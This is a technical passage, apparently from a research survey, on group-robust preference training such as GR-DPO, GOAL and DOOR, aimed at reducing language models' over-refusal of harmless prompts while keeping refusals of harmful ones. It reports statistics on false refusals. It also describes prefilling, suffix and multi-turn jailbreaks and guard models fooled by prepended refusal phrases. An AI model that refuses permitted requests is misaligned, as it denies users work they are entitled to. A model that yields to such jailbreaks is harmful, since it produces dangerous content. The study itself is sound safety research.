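Refusal data have the same structure as the bird task. Ordinary and benign-sensitive prompts both call for an answer, so the 900/50/50 dataset has 950 pairs where the model should answer and 50 where it should refuse. Randomly deleting answer pairs until the two classes are equal would leave only two or three benign-sensitive pairs, so the model would see almost no harmless uses of "kill". LaBonte and colleagues propose deleting some of the larger class and then sampling evenly from both classes. This did better than deletion or even sampling alone on birds and toxic comments.

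Group DRO is highly sensitive early in training to the starting parameters and to noisy examples in small groups, according to *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026). The method in that paper keeps the group weights equal for the first few passes through the data, then lets them adapt. A developer could do the same with GR-DPO to keep a few mislabelled benign-sensitive pairs from dominating training before the model has learned anything useful.

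*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested group DRO on image classifiers trained on very little data with strong shortcuts. Methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and another method based on group labels. The most consistent one adds counterfactual images, which keep most of a picture but change the feature behind the classifier's decision, to the training data. For refusals, a similar approach would add matched prompts such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person", which give the model evidence about intent that reweighting existing prompts cannot supply. The study also found that rare groups had too few validation examples to tune any method reliably.

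### Overlap inside language models

Experiments can test whether a language model is more like the keyword model or has a usable feature of intent. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such a feature in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded each layer's internal activity at the end of a prompt and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell 100 harmful prompts from 100 ordinary ones. The probes did this accurately, but they mostly classified a set of 100 benign-sensitive prompts as harmful.

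That result fits the keyword explanation, but it doesn't prove that the models lack a feature that represents intent. The probes' training data contained no benign-sensitive prompts. Harmful and ordinary prompts differ in both topic and purpose, so a probe could separate them by topic alone and would misclassify a harmless question about a dangerous topic. A probe trained on all three groups would be a fairer test.

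Zhang and colleagues also translated the activity at each layer into the words it made most likely. Ordinary prompts produced words like "sure" and "glad", and harmful ones produced "sorry" and "unfortunately". Benign-sensitive prompts produced both kinds, which suggests the model's internal activity partly supported answering even when refusal was more likely.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct signs of such evidence. In plots of Llama-2-7B-Chat's internal activity, harmful and benign-sensitive prompts were visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped increasingly in later layers. The plots show only two dimensions, so they could miss remaining differences between the groups in those later layers. In a similar plot by Zhang and colleagues of another model's final layer, two dimensions captured only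 47% of the variation.

The gradients of individual training examples also show how training on one group affects the other. The gradients for refusing harmful prompts were very similar and lay mostly along a few directions, while those for ordinary and benign-sensitive prompts varied more. Refusals of harmful prompts therefore reinforce one another in training, whereas helpful answers to different harmless questions push the model in partly different directions.

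Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of the loss on harmful prompts. For a benign-sensitive prompt, let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ be the loss gradient if the target were a refusal, and $g_{\text{help}}$ the loss gradient for the correct, helpful answer. After one small training step on harmful prompts with learning rate $\eta$, the log-probability of the refusal relative to the helpful answer changes by approximately

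$$\eta\,\big\langle g_{\text{refuse}}-g_{\text{help}},\,\bar g\big\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is larger when two gradients point in more similar directions. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful gradients were more similar to $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than to $g_{\text{help}}$, so learning to refuse the question about the neighbour tends to make the model more likely to refuse the Python question, even if every label is correct.

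A developer could weaken this effect by giving harmful prompts less weight, as GR-DPO does when benign-sensitive prompts have the highest loss. Chen, Hao and colleagues decided against this because the model learns to refuse dangerous requests from the same gradients. Their method, GOAL, leaves the harmful gradients unchanged. It removes the part of each benign-sensitive gradient that lies along the ten main refusal directions, and adds a loss that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two groups of prompts.

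Training used only 500 examples: 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 benign-sensitive. The table compares GOAL with ordinary fine-tuning on a training set built in the same way. OR-Bench-Hard and OKTest contain harmless prompts that look harmful, and OR-Bench-Hard also supplied some of the training prompts.

| Model | Training | Answered, OR-Bench-Hard | Answered, OKTest | Safety score, JailbreakBench |
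|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | None | 62.3% | 64.0% | 0.90 |
| Gemma-7B-it | Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.1% | 74.7% | 0.96 |
| Gemma-7B-it | GOAL | 70.1% | 87.3% | 0.97 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 26.5% | 76.0% | 0.96 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 92.3% | 0.96 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GOAL | 77.0% | 97.0% | 0.96 |

On Llama, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement, so adding 100 well-chosen benign-sensitive prompts may matter more than how GOAL combines the gradients. On Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning increased false refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, and GOAL reversed that increase. GOAL's projection leaves the harmful gradients unchanged, so they still affect benign-sensitive prompts. The theory therefore only partly explains why GOAL works. The experiments fine-tuned on target answers instead of preference pairs and didn't include group DRO.

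The choice of layers also mattered. Llama answered 56.0% of OR-Bench-Hard when Chen, Hao and colleagues applied GOAL only to layers 23 to 32, compared with 77.0% when they applied it to layers 12 to 22 or to all layers. This is a reason for caution about the convergence proof for GR-DPO, which applies only to cases like fine-tuning the last layer alone. If the distinction between harmful and benign-sensitive prompts is clearest in the middle of the network and fades later, a method that adjusts only the last layer would be closer to the keyword model, where changing the group weights mostly trades one kind of error for the other.

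## Whether preference loss shows which prompts are served worst

GR-DPO's group weights help only if the group with the highest preference loss is also the one the model serves worst. This condition can fail because disagreement among labellers can keep a group's loss high even when more training can't lower it, and because a group's loss can fall while the model's replies get worse.

### Disagreement among labellers

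As in the previous section's example of ties, disagreement sets a minimum for a group's loss, and lowering another group's loss below that minimum does not improve the worst-group objective. This effect is strongest for borderline prompts. If labellers split 70% to 30% on whether to answer and the dataset records every vote, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.61, compared with about 0.10 for a harmful pair on which they split 98% to 2%. Both losses start at 0.69, so even perfect training can lower the borderline loss by only 0.08. The harmful group's loss could then stay at 0.60 without raising the worst-group loss. On a pair with unanimous labels, a loss of 0.60 means an implied preference of only about 0.55 for the safe answer.

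The adaptive weights make this worse. Suppose the harmful group's loss is 0.40. In the full-batch version with a step size of 1, each step multiplies the ratio of the borderline group's weight to the harmful group's by $e^{0.21}$, or about 1.23. After 20 steps the ratio has grown 67-fold. Nearly all the weight is then on the borderline group, whose average gradient is zero at its lowest loss. That group can't improve, and the harmful group hardly learns.

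The three-group scheme leaves out borderline prompts, but some will be sorted into the groups by mistake. If a quarter of the benign-sensitive pairs split 70/30 and the rest 98/2, the group's lowest reachable loss is 0.23, up from 0.10 if they all split 98/2. Missing information can also raise the lowest loss. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) proves that two groups from the same population can have different lowest losses just because one has more tests on record. Similarly, labellers will probably agree more about a question on opening a locked car if the user mentions being a locksmith.

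Many datasets keep only one verdict per pair, which hides disagreement. In their opinion experiment, Ramesh and colleagues always made a country's most popular answer the winner, whether 40% or 95% of people had chosen it. The experiment therefore couldn't show how well worst-group training works when a group is divided. A large network can also memorize single verdicts, which pushes its training loss below 0.61 without it learning anything about similar questions.

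### Subtracting a baseline

One remedy is to compare each group's loss with the lowest loss it could have. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, call the difference regret and minimize the largest one. For preference loss, their objective would be

$$\min_\pi\max_g\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)-\min_{\pi'}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi',\mathcal{D}_g)\Big).$$

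In this invented example, worst-group training would concentrate on the borderline prompts, while minimax regret would concentrate on the harmful ones.

| Group | Current loss | Lowest reachable loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Clearly harmful | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Benign-sensitive | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Agarwal and Zhang show the difference with two sources of numbers. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as an estimate of both averages, with squared error as the loss. The estimate 0.3 is fairly close to both averages (0.1 and 0.5), but its loss on the random source is 0.29, compared with 0.26 for 0.6. Minimizing the worst loss therefore selects 0.6, which has a regret of 0.21 on the constant source. Choosing 0.3 gives a regret of at most 0.03 on either source. The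 random source has the higher loss under both estimates only because its noise adds 0.25 to the loss of any estimate.

Regret can also lead to a poor choice. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, the first of three models has losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, the second has 0.5 and 0.9, and the third has just over 0.5 on the first group and 0.4 on the second. The first is like a model that answers every prompt, which does perfectly on harmless prompts and terribly on harmful ones. Its loss of 0 is the baseline for the first group, so the third model's largest regret is slightly above the second model's 0.5. Minimax regret therefore selects the second model, even though its loss on the second group is more than double the third model's. Agarwal and Zhang concede that the third model, which worst-group training selects, is arguably the right choice.

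In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used a practical version of the idea to choose the mix of text for pretraining a language model. They trained a small baseline model in the ordinary way, then trained a second small model with group DRO on the *excess loss*, which is its loss minus the baseline's. Text that is inherently hard to predict has a high loss in both models, so it gets little extra weight. They then sampled data according to the average group weights and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on it.

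Trained on text from 22 sources, the large model matched the accuracy of ordinary training in 2.6 times fewer steps, and its final accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher. Xie and colleagues didn't get the same gains when they set the weights by the second model's raw loss, as GR-DPO does.

Xie and colleagues used group DRO only to find a weight for each data source, and their results suggest this was the right choice. Among models with 1 billion parameters, the one trained directly with group DRO predicted text worse than an ordinary model on all 22 sources. A new model trained on data sampled according to the weights from that run did better than the ordinary model on 19. They suspect that multiplying the loss by a weight works less well than sampling a source more often. GR-DPO multiplies the loss, so a developer might get better results by training a new model on data sampled according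 to GR-DPO's final weights.

Training the two small models took 8% of the compute needed for the large one. In preference training, a baseline as large as the final model would roughly double the compute. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm needs even more, since its running time grows with the square of the number of examples. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that, in its setting, regret-based methods become NP-hard under general convex constraints, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

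Choosing a baseline for refusals is also difficult. DPO's reference model can't serve as one because its margin is zero on every pair, so its loss is 0.69 for every group. A model trained on the pooled data may have the same fault the developer wants to fix. In the background section's example, such a model had an average loss of 1.31 on benign-sensitive prompts. With that model as the baseline, a new model that refused just as many harmless questions would have no excess loss, and the group would get no help.

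*ProMix* (2026), which selects training data for robots, reduces this risk by training its baseline on an equal mixture of sources. A developer could also train a separate baseline on each group. But a large model could memorize a group of 50 benign-sensitive pairs, and subtracting its near-zero training loss would change almost nothing. The developer would need held-out pairs to estimate the lowest reachable loss, and could hold out only a few of the 50.

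### Discarding suspicious pairs

Wrong labels also raise a group's loss, and worst-case methods can be very sensitive to them. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the waterbird task fell from 90.6% to 52.2% when 30% of the labels were wrong, according to *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026).

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found the same weakness in methods without named groups. On a dataset for predicting reoffending, two such methods were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated from one pass over the data to the next. Both became accurate and stable after the researchers removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training examples that an ordinary model fitted worst. Reversing 20% of the remaining labels made both methods unreliable again but hardly affected ordinary training.

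Their remedy, outlier-robust DRO, discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses and finds the worst case among the remaining examples. The developer chooses $\varepsilon$ because the true share of bad examples is unknown.

For refusals, this could discard the wrong pairs. In the background section's example, 50 of the 1,000 pairs were benign-sensitive and had a loss of 1.31, while the rest had a loss of 0.31. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the method would discard all 50 benign-sensitive pairs. It would also favour the majority when labellers disagree. If 70% of labellers want an answer and the model's implied preference is 0.7, each majority vote has a loss of 0.36 and each minority vote a loss of 1.20, so the method would discard minority votes first.

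*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the filter is a heuristic without a convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

A newer method, *PLC-DPO* (2026), estimates whether each preference pair is correct, reversed or tied, which at least distinguishes labelling mistakes from close calls. In tests with the winner and loser swapped in 5% to 30% of training pairs, it did better than the rival methods at every rate. But its estimates come from the trained model's own margin, so it may treat a correct pair as reversed if the model is confidently wrong about it.

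### IPO's finite target

Labeller disagreement limits how far the IPO loss can fall, even though IPO has a finite target margin. With $\beta=0.1$ the target margin is 5, and the loss starts at 25. If labellers split 70/30, the best margin is 2 and the lowest average loss is 21. A harmful-prompt pair on which all labellers agree has a margin of only about 0.4 when its loss is 21. Improving that pair would not reduce the worst-group loss that GR-IPO minimizes while the borderline group stayed at 21.

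The finite target instead addresses DPO's tendency to overfit single verdicts. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes IPO as maximizing the probability that labellers prefer the model's answer to a fixed comparison model's, minus a KL penalty. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains that this probability can't exceed 1, whereas DPO's implicit reward is unlimited and can overwhelm the KL penalty.

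A model can also reach IPO's target and still give the wrong answer a higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that this target is a fixed improvement over the reference model, whatever the reference model's starting preference. In the earlier numerical example, the reference model gave the explanation of how to stop a Python process a log-probability of −40 and the refusal −12, a difference of −28. An IPO loss of zero would change that difference to −23, so the refusal would still be more likely. To make the two answers equally likely, the developer would need a target of 28, which means lowering $\beta$ to about 0.018.

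### Lower loss, fewer refusals

DPO and IPO compare two recorded answers, and their losses depend only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. The loss can fall while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected answer's log-probability drops faster. The lost probability goes to answers that aren't in the pair.

In an invented example, a model can give three replies to the question about killing a neighbour. Two of them are refusals, which form the training pair, and $\beta$ is 1.

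| Reply | Role in the pair | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a crisis helpline | Preferred | 50% | 20% |
| Curt refusal | Rejected | 40% | 2% |
| Usable advice | Not in the pair | 10% | 78% |

The preferred refusal is now 0.4 times as likely as before and the curt one 0.05 times as likely, so the implied preference for the first over the second is 8/9. The loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.12. GR-DPO would therefore lower the harmful group's weight relative to any group with a higher loss, even though the model was starting to comply with harmful prompts.

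In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that this happens in real models. They call the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". It appeared even when they trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. After they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

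They explain this through the vectors that represent words in the model. Training moves the model in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. If the two words have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction may point towards a word with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

They then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each request. They always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal, and used a reward model to rank responses of the same type. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. On the training requests, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the loss fell as intended. The rates fell by similar amounts on test requests. Nothing in the training data rewarded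 helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety can't explain the drop.

Razin and colleagues prevented the problem by keeping only the 5% of pairs whose two answers the model represented least similarly. Training on these pairs increased refusals. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred answer also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised them less. A separate set of answers from many models, labelled by people, caused no displacement.

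The three-group scheme avoids part of this danger because its harmful and benign-sensitive pairs each contrast a refusal with an answer, and such pairs tended to have lower similarity scores. Ordinary pairs are more exposed because they usually contain two attempts at the same task, although displacement for these pairs may just produce another acceptable answer.

### Training refusals directly

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO's loss is poorly suited to teaching refusals even when the pairs are good. Let $s$ be the score a model gives an answer before converting scores into probabilities. For a pair with a refusal as the winner, one DPO step moves the parameters in the direction

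$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big(\nabla_\theta s_{\text{refusal}}-\nabla_\theta s_{\text{harmful}}\big).$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ is 0.5 when training starts and less than 0.05 once the scaled margin reaches 3. A model can reach that margin mainly by making the recorded harmful answer less likely. The training signal towards refusing then weakens, even if refusal is still unlikely. The expression also has no term that lowers the scores of other answers, so a different harmful answer may become more likely.

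Their method, DOOR (dual-objective optimization for refusal), replaces the comparison with two separate terms:

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x,\,y_h^{<k})\;-\;\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}\Big).$$

The first term trains the model to give the refusal $y_s$, even after the opening words $y_h^{<k}$ of a harmful answer. Its gradient on the refusal's score doesn't shrink as the margin grows. The second term makes the harmful answer $y_h$ less likely than it was under the reference model. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the words that matter most in a refusal, such as "cannot". Zhao and colleagues also trained on ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness.

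They tested the models with three kinds of attack. Prefilling begins the model's response with the start of a harmful answer, a suffix attack adds text optimized to make the model comply, and a multi-turn attack leads up to the harmful request over several messages. The table shows how often prefilling and suffix attacks succeeded and how often the models refused XSTest prompts.

| Training | Llama-3-8B: prefilling | Llama-3-8B: suffix | Llama-3-8B: XSTest refusals | Gemma-2-2B: prefilling | Gemma-2-2B: suffix | Gemma-2-2B: XSTest refusals |
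|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 40.9% | 34.6% | 19.0% | 42.2% |
| Refusal examples only | 7.1% | 14.3% | 39.6% | 1.0% | 15.6% | 40.0% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 45.6% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 43.8% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 40.7% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.0% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 44.0% |

DOOR resisted prefilling and suffix attacks better than DPO and refused fewer XSTest prompts. Training on refusal examples alone accounted for most of its advantage against prefilling, while the second term mainly helped against suffix attacks. None of the methods in the table did well against multi-turn attacks, which succeeded against DOOR about half the time.

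The XSTest figures may include correct refusals. Zhao and colleagues describe them as refusals of harmless prompts, but rates of 40% or more are very high for models without extra safety training. Harmful prompts make up 44% of the full test, so the figures would also be consistent with refusal rates over all 450 prompts, in which case most of these refusals would be correct.

The probability of the recorded refusals also predicts DPO's results poorly. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave those refusals a lower probability than the original model did, yet prefilling succeeded less often, presumably because the DPO model refused in different wording. Razin and colleagues saw refusals collapse as the loss fell, so a developer can't infer the refusal rate from either a low or a high loss.

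A developer could set the group weights from measured errors instead of the loss. At intervals during training, the model would answer a sample of prompts from each group, and a grader would count false refusals and harmful compliance. The groups with the highest error rates would gain weight. The weights would then reflect the model's actual responses, but training would be slower and the grader's mistakes would affect the weights.

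### How bad each error is

Even accurate error rates would not show how much each error matters. Suppose a service receives 10,000 benign-sensitive requests and 100 harmful ones in a day. Model C wrongly refuses 4% of the benign-sensitive requests and complies with 4% of the harmful ones, giving 400 false refusals and 4 harmful answers. Model D's rates are 5% and 3%, giving 500 false refusals and 3 harmful answers. A worst-group rule selects model C, which avoids 100 false refusals but gives one more harmful answer.

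That may be sensible if the harmful answer is an insult, but hardly if it is a workable plan for a poisoning. If the service received equal numbers of benign and harmful requests, the choice would be between one false refusal and one harmful answer, and the rule would still select model C. Using the rule therefore implies a judgement about severity, even if nobody made that judgement deliberately.

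Preference losses make that judgement harder to see. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.50 on benign-sensitive pairs and 0.10 on harmful pairs, while another has a loss of 0.49 on both. GR-DPO's objective ranks the second model higher. Moving from the first model to the second would lower the implied preference for refusing from 0.90 to 0.61 on a harmful pair with a typical loss, and would bring only a tiny improvement on benign-sensitive pairs. The objective would favour the same trade-off in the other direction if the harmful group had the higher loss.

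Defenders of worst-group training can reply that nothing forces a developer to compare raw losses. The developer can multiply each group's loss by a scale $s_g$ or add an offset $c_g$:

$$\min_\pi\max_g\big(s_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)+c_g\big).$$

With a scale of 6 on the harmful group and 1 on the benign-sensitive group, a harmful loss of 0.10 and a benign-sensitive loss of 0.60 count as equally bad. Adding an offset of 0.50 to the harmful loss instead also makes them equal. But once the benign-sensitive loss falls below 0.50, the harmful group with its offset is always the worst, even at a loss of zero, so training does nothing more to reduce the benign-sensitive loss. With the scale, both losses can keep falling in proportion.

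Sagawa and colleagues found that an offset that corrects for group size can overcompensate. On the bird task, accuracy was balanced across groups at $C=2$, but at $C=4$ the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

This reply answers the objection, but it brings back the choices that worst-group training seemed to avoid. Minimizing the largest adjusted loss is the same as finding the smallest $t$ for which some model satisfies

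$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)\le\frac{t-c_g}{s_g}\qquad\text{for every group } g.$$

These are limits on each group's loss, but they tighten together as $t$ falls instead of staying where the developer set them. If the loss is convex, the same model also minimizes a weighted sum of the group losses, in which each group's weight is its scale times its adaptive weight.

The adaptive weights are still useful because they adjust for a group's size and difficulty, so the developer has to decide only how bad its errors are. But a scale of 6 on a preference loss doesn't mean that one harmful answer is as bad as six false refusals. To express that, the developer would have to count errors and factor in how often users send each kind of request.

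## Whether prompt groups can be labelled and the gains carry over to new prompts

Worst-group training depends on how the developer sorts the training prompts into groups. If a harmful request ends up in the benign-sensitive group, training rewards the model for complying with it. Even if every label is correct, the groups contain only the prompts the developer collected, and users will phrase their requests differently.

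### Intent, wording and context

XSTest's matched pairs are easy to sort because each prompt shows what the user wants. It is harder to sort a question about opening a locked car, which could come from the owner or a thief. The right response can also depend on the product. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) gives the example of a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant built on the same model. Both should answer factual questions about an election, but they may need different limits on political persuasion. A developer has to set these limits before labelling the prompts, and labels from a public dataset may not match them.

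López-Ávila and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-8B could learn to refuse requests for propaganda and targeted manipulation while still answering other political questions. Training on harmful political requests alone raised refusals of such requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. It also raised false refusals on XSTest from 2% to 74%, although most XSTest prompts have nothing to do with political persuasion.

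They then rewrote each harmful training request in two ways, as a harmful paraphrase and as a benign request on the same subject. They tested the model on 1,539 new pairs from a separate collection of prompts. Adding the rewritten pairs to the training data cut refusals of the benign versions from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful versions fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The higher of the two error rates therefore fell from 32.9% (benign requests refused) to 12.3% (harmful requests not refused) without adaptive weights. The training sets also differed in other ways, so the pairs may not explain the whole improvement.

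Models can treat prompts unequally even within a well-defined group. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four safety benchmarks. The models often refused benign prompts about prominent racial and religious groups but gave much weaker protection against attacks on disabled people.

### Errors by automatic labellers

Reading thousands of prompts takes a lot of work, so developers often use a guard model, a separate classifier that judges whether a prompt or response is harmful. The guard model's categories may not fit the developer's policy. According to López-Ávila and colleagues, on elections, LlamaGuard-3 covers only false information about electoral systems and processes. A developer who relied on it could put requests for political manipulation in a benign group.

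Guards also make mistakes within their own categories. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guards on model responses, and on one test set the guards recognized 62% to 81% of the harmful responses. These rates don't apply directly to prompts, but a preference dataset also needs labels for responses, because the preferred answer to a harmful request has to be the safe one.

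Feng and colleagues found that refusal phrases can mislead guards. They added each of three refusal sentences in turn to the start of harmful responses, leaving the harmful content unchanged. For 37.7% of the responses, at least one of the three changed the verdict of the guard WildGuard from harmful to harmless, compared with only 0.7% for three sentences that didn't express a refusal. A developer who used this guard to choose winners could therefore reward replies that open with a refusal and then give harmful advice.

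The likely cause is the guard's training data. WildGuard's dataset has 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. Two guards trained on more varied safe responses were much less sensitive to the added refusals, with rates of about 5%.

Feng and colleagues cite Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO paper when they describe this misleading association, but they don't test group DRO. Instead, they switch off a small share of the guard's internal components. This reduced the average rate of changed verdicts across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%. Group DRO would have had few examples of the group it would need to protect, which is harmful responses that contain a refusal. WildGuard's dataset has none in its responses to harmful prompts, so reweighting couldn't help there, and the other dataset they examined has only 114 among 43,074.

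Automatic checks can also remove difficult prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues had the model write its own refusals and used WildGuard to check them. After one attempt per prompt, 8,009 of 40,293 harmful prompts (19.9%) had no accepted refusal. The researchers suggest that these may be the hardest examples. If a developer drops them, the harmful group becomes easier than the requests users will send, and its loss is misleadingly low. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the number of prompts without an accepted refusal to 79.

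### How a few wrong labels mislead the worst-group rule

Suppose the dataset of 900 ordinary, 50 benign-sensitive and 50 harmful pairs has 5 harmful requests mislabelled as benign-sensitive. The recorded winner in those 5 pairs is the compliant answer. Suppose also that the model treats all 55 harmful requests alike, and that its loss is 0.10 on the ordinary pairs and the 45 genuine benign-sensitive pairs.

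| Implied preference for refusing harmful requests | Loss, harmful group | Loss, benign-sensitive group | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

In the first row, the model handles both kinds of request well. But the five mislabelled pairs each have a loss of 3.00, which raises the benign-sensitive group's average from 0.10 to 0.39. Worst-group training would then make the model less inclined to refuse harmful requests, until its preference for refusing them fell to about 0.78. This would not improve how the model handles genuine benign-sensitive questions.

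Average training would settle at 0.91, because there are 50 correct labels for harmful requests and only 5 wrong ones. The mistakes do more damage under the worst-group rule because they make up a tenth of a small group. The same five pairs would raise the ordinary group's loss by less than 0.02.

The lowest miss rate Feng and colleagues found for guards on responses was 19%. A guard that missed harmful prompts at that rate would move nine or ten of the 50 harmful prompts into a benign group. With groups this small, people can recheck every pair, which would be safer than automatically discarding the pairs with the highest losses.

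### New prompts within a known group

As Jian and Yang noted, group DRO's guarantee covers changes in the mix of groups but not changes within them. Suppose 40 of the 50 benign-sensitive training pairs concern computing, with an average loss of 0.10, and 10 concern fiction, with an average loss of 0.90. The group's average loss is 0.26. If four fifths of users' benign-sensitive questions concern fiction and the rest concern computing, the average rises to 0.74, even if the proportions of the three groups stay the same.

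This example has some training pairs about fiction. If the data contained none, the group's loss could approach zero while the model still refused every question about a fictional murder. Increasing the group's weight would only make the model fit the computing questions more closely. TPO's prompt-level protection covers some variations close to the training prompts, but it can't make up for a subject missing from the data.

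Training is more likely to carry over to new wordings if the model represents intent separately from vocabulary. Chen, Hao and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-7B-Chat's internal activity for 200 harmful and 200 benign-sensitive prompts. At layer 13 of 32, a probe gave a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher harm score than a randomly chosen benign-sensitive one 86% of the time. At layer 29 the figure was 68%, and guessing would give 50%. These figures match the pattern in their plots and suggest that Llama, unlike the keyword model, has some information about intent. However, the probes may instead have used differences in style between the two sets.

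Training on one group can also change the model's behaviour on another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracks refusals during safety training for a harmful question about "terminating people" and a harmless one about eliminating jobs at a company. In two models, the probabilities of refusing these questions rose and fell together, while the probability of refusing a question about hurricanes hardly changed. The comparison uses only one prompt of each kind, but its result is consistent with the larger gradient comparison by Chen, Hao and colleagues.

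### What benign training prompts need to contain

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that safety training also teaches models to refuse the harmless parts of harmful requests. They used GPT-4o to make harmful training requests harmless with as few changes as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about accessing the cabinet legally.

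They then trained a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little. The loss weighted harmful examples at 0.2 and benign ones at 0.8. Training raised the model's refusal rate on the harmless versions from 3.6% to 71.4%. When GPT-4o reworded these prompts but kept all their content, the model still refused 70.6%. The rate fell to 64.3% when the rewording could drop one detail and to 45.4% when it could drop several. The false refusals therefore depended on more than the exact words, and became less common as prompts moved further from the harmful training data.

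Xue and colleagues next used 248 of these harmless versions as the benign training data and compared them with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Koala contains general user requests, and SORRY-Bench contains harmful ones.

| Model | Benign training data | Refusals, Koala | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Before safety training | 5.00% | 16.83% | 85.71% |
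| Llama 3 | General instructions | 57.22% | 99.85% | 1.36% |
| Llama 3 | Matched prompts | 21.11% | 59.21% | 7.95% |
| Qwen2.5 | Before safety training | 3.33% | 10.39% | 90.67% |
| Qwen2.5 | General instructions | 43.33% | 99.55% | 0.45% |
| Qwen2.5 | Matched prompts | 15.00% | 51.55% | 4.85% |

The 248 matched prompts prevented far more false refusals than the much larger general set, but also led to slightly more harmful compliance. Similarity to the harmful training data mattered. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched prompts with the two less similar versions, the Llama model's refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6% with one version and 60.3% with the other.

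Xue and colleagues write that their method reduced refusals below the level before safety training. Their results for these two models contradict this, since refusals were higher on nine of the ten benign tests and equal on the tenth. They also identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, and this method can miscount replies such as GPT-4's advice about the dead hamster.

These results suggest that the choice of benign-sensitive prompts matters at least as much as their weight. Some improvements carry over to other test sets. Chen, Hao and colleagues ran an experiment with 100 benign-sensitive training prompts, none of them from the CoCoNot dataset. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 88.1% of CoCoNot's harmless prompts, up from 72.0%. The newer Qwen3-8B already answered 93.9% before this training and improved by less than a percentage point.

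### Grouping versions of the same request

*Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses groups to teach a model that changing a request's framing doesn't change its intent. Safety datasets often include harmful requests disguised as fiction or academic work. If harmless requests never appear in those framings, the model may learn to refuse any request framed that way.

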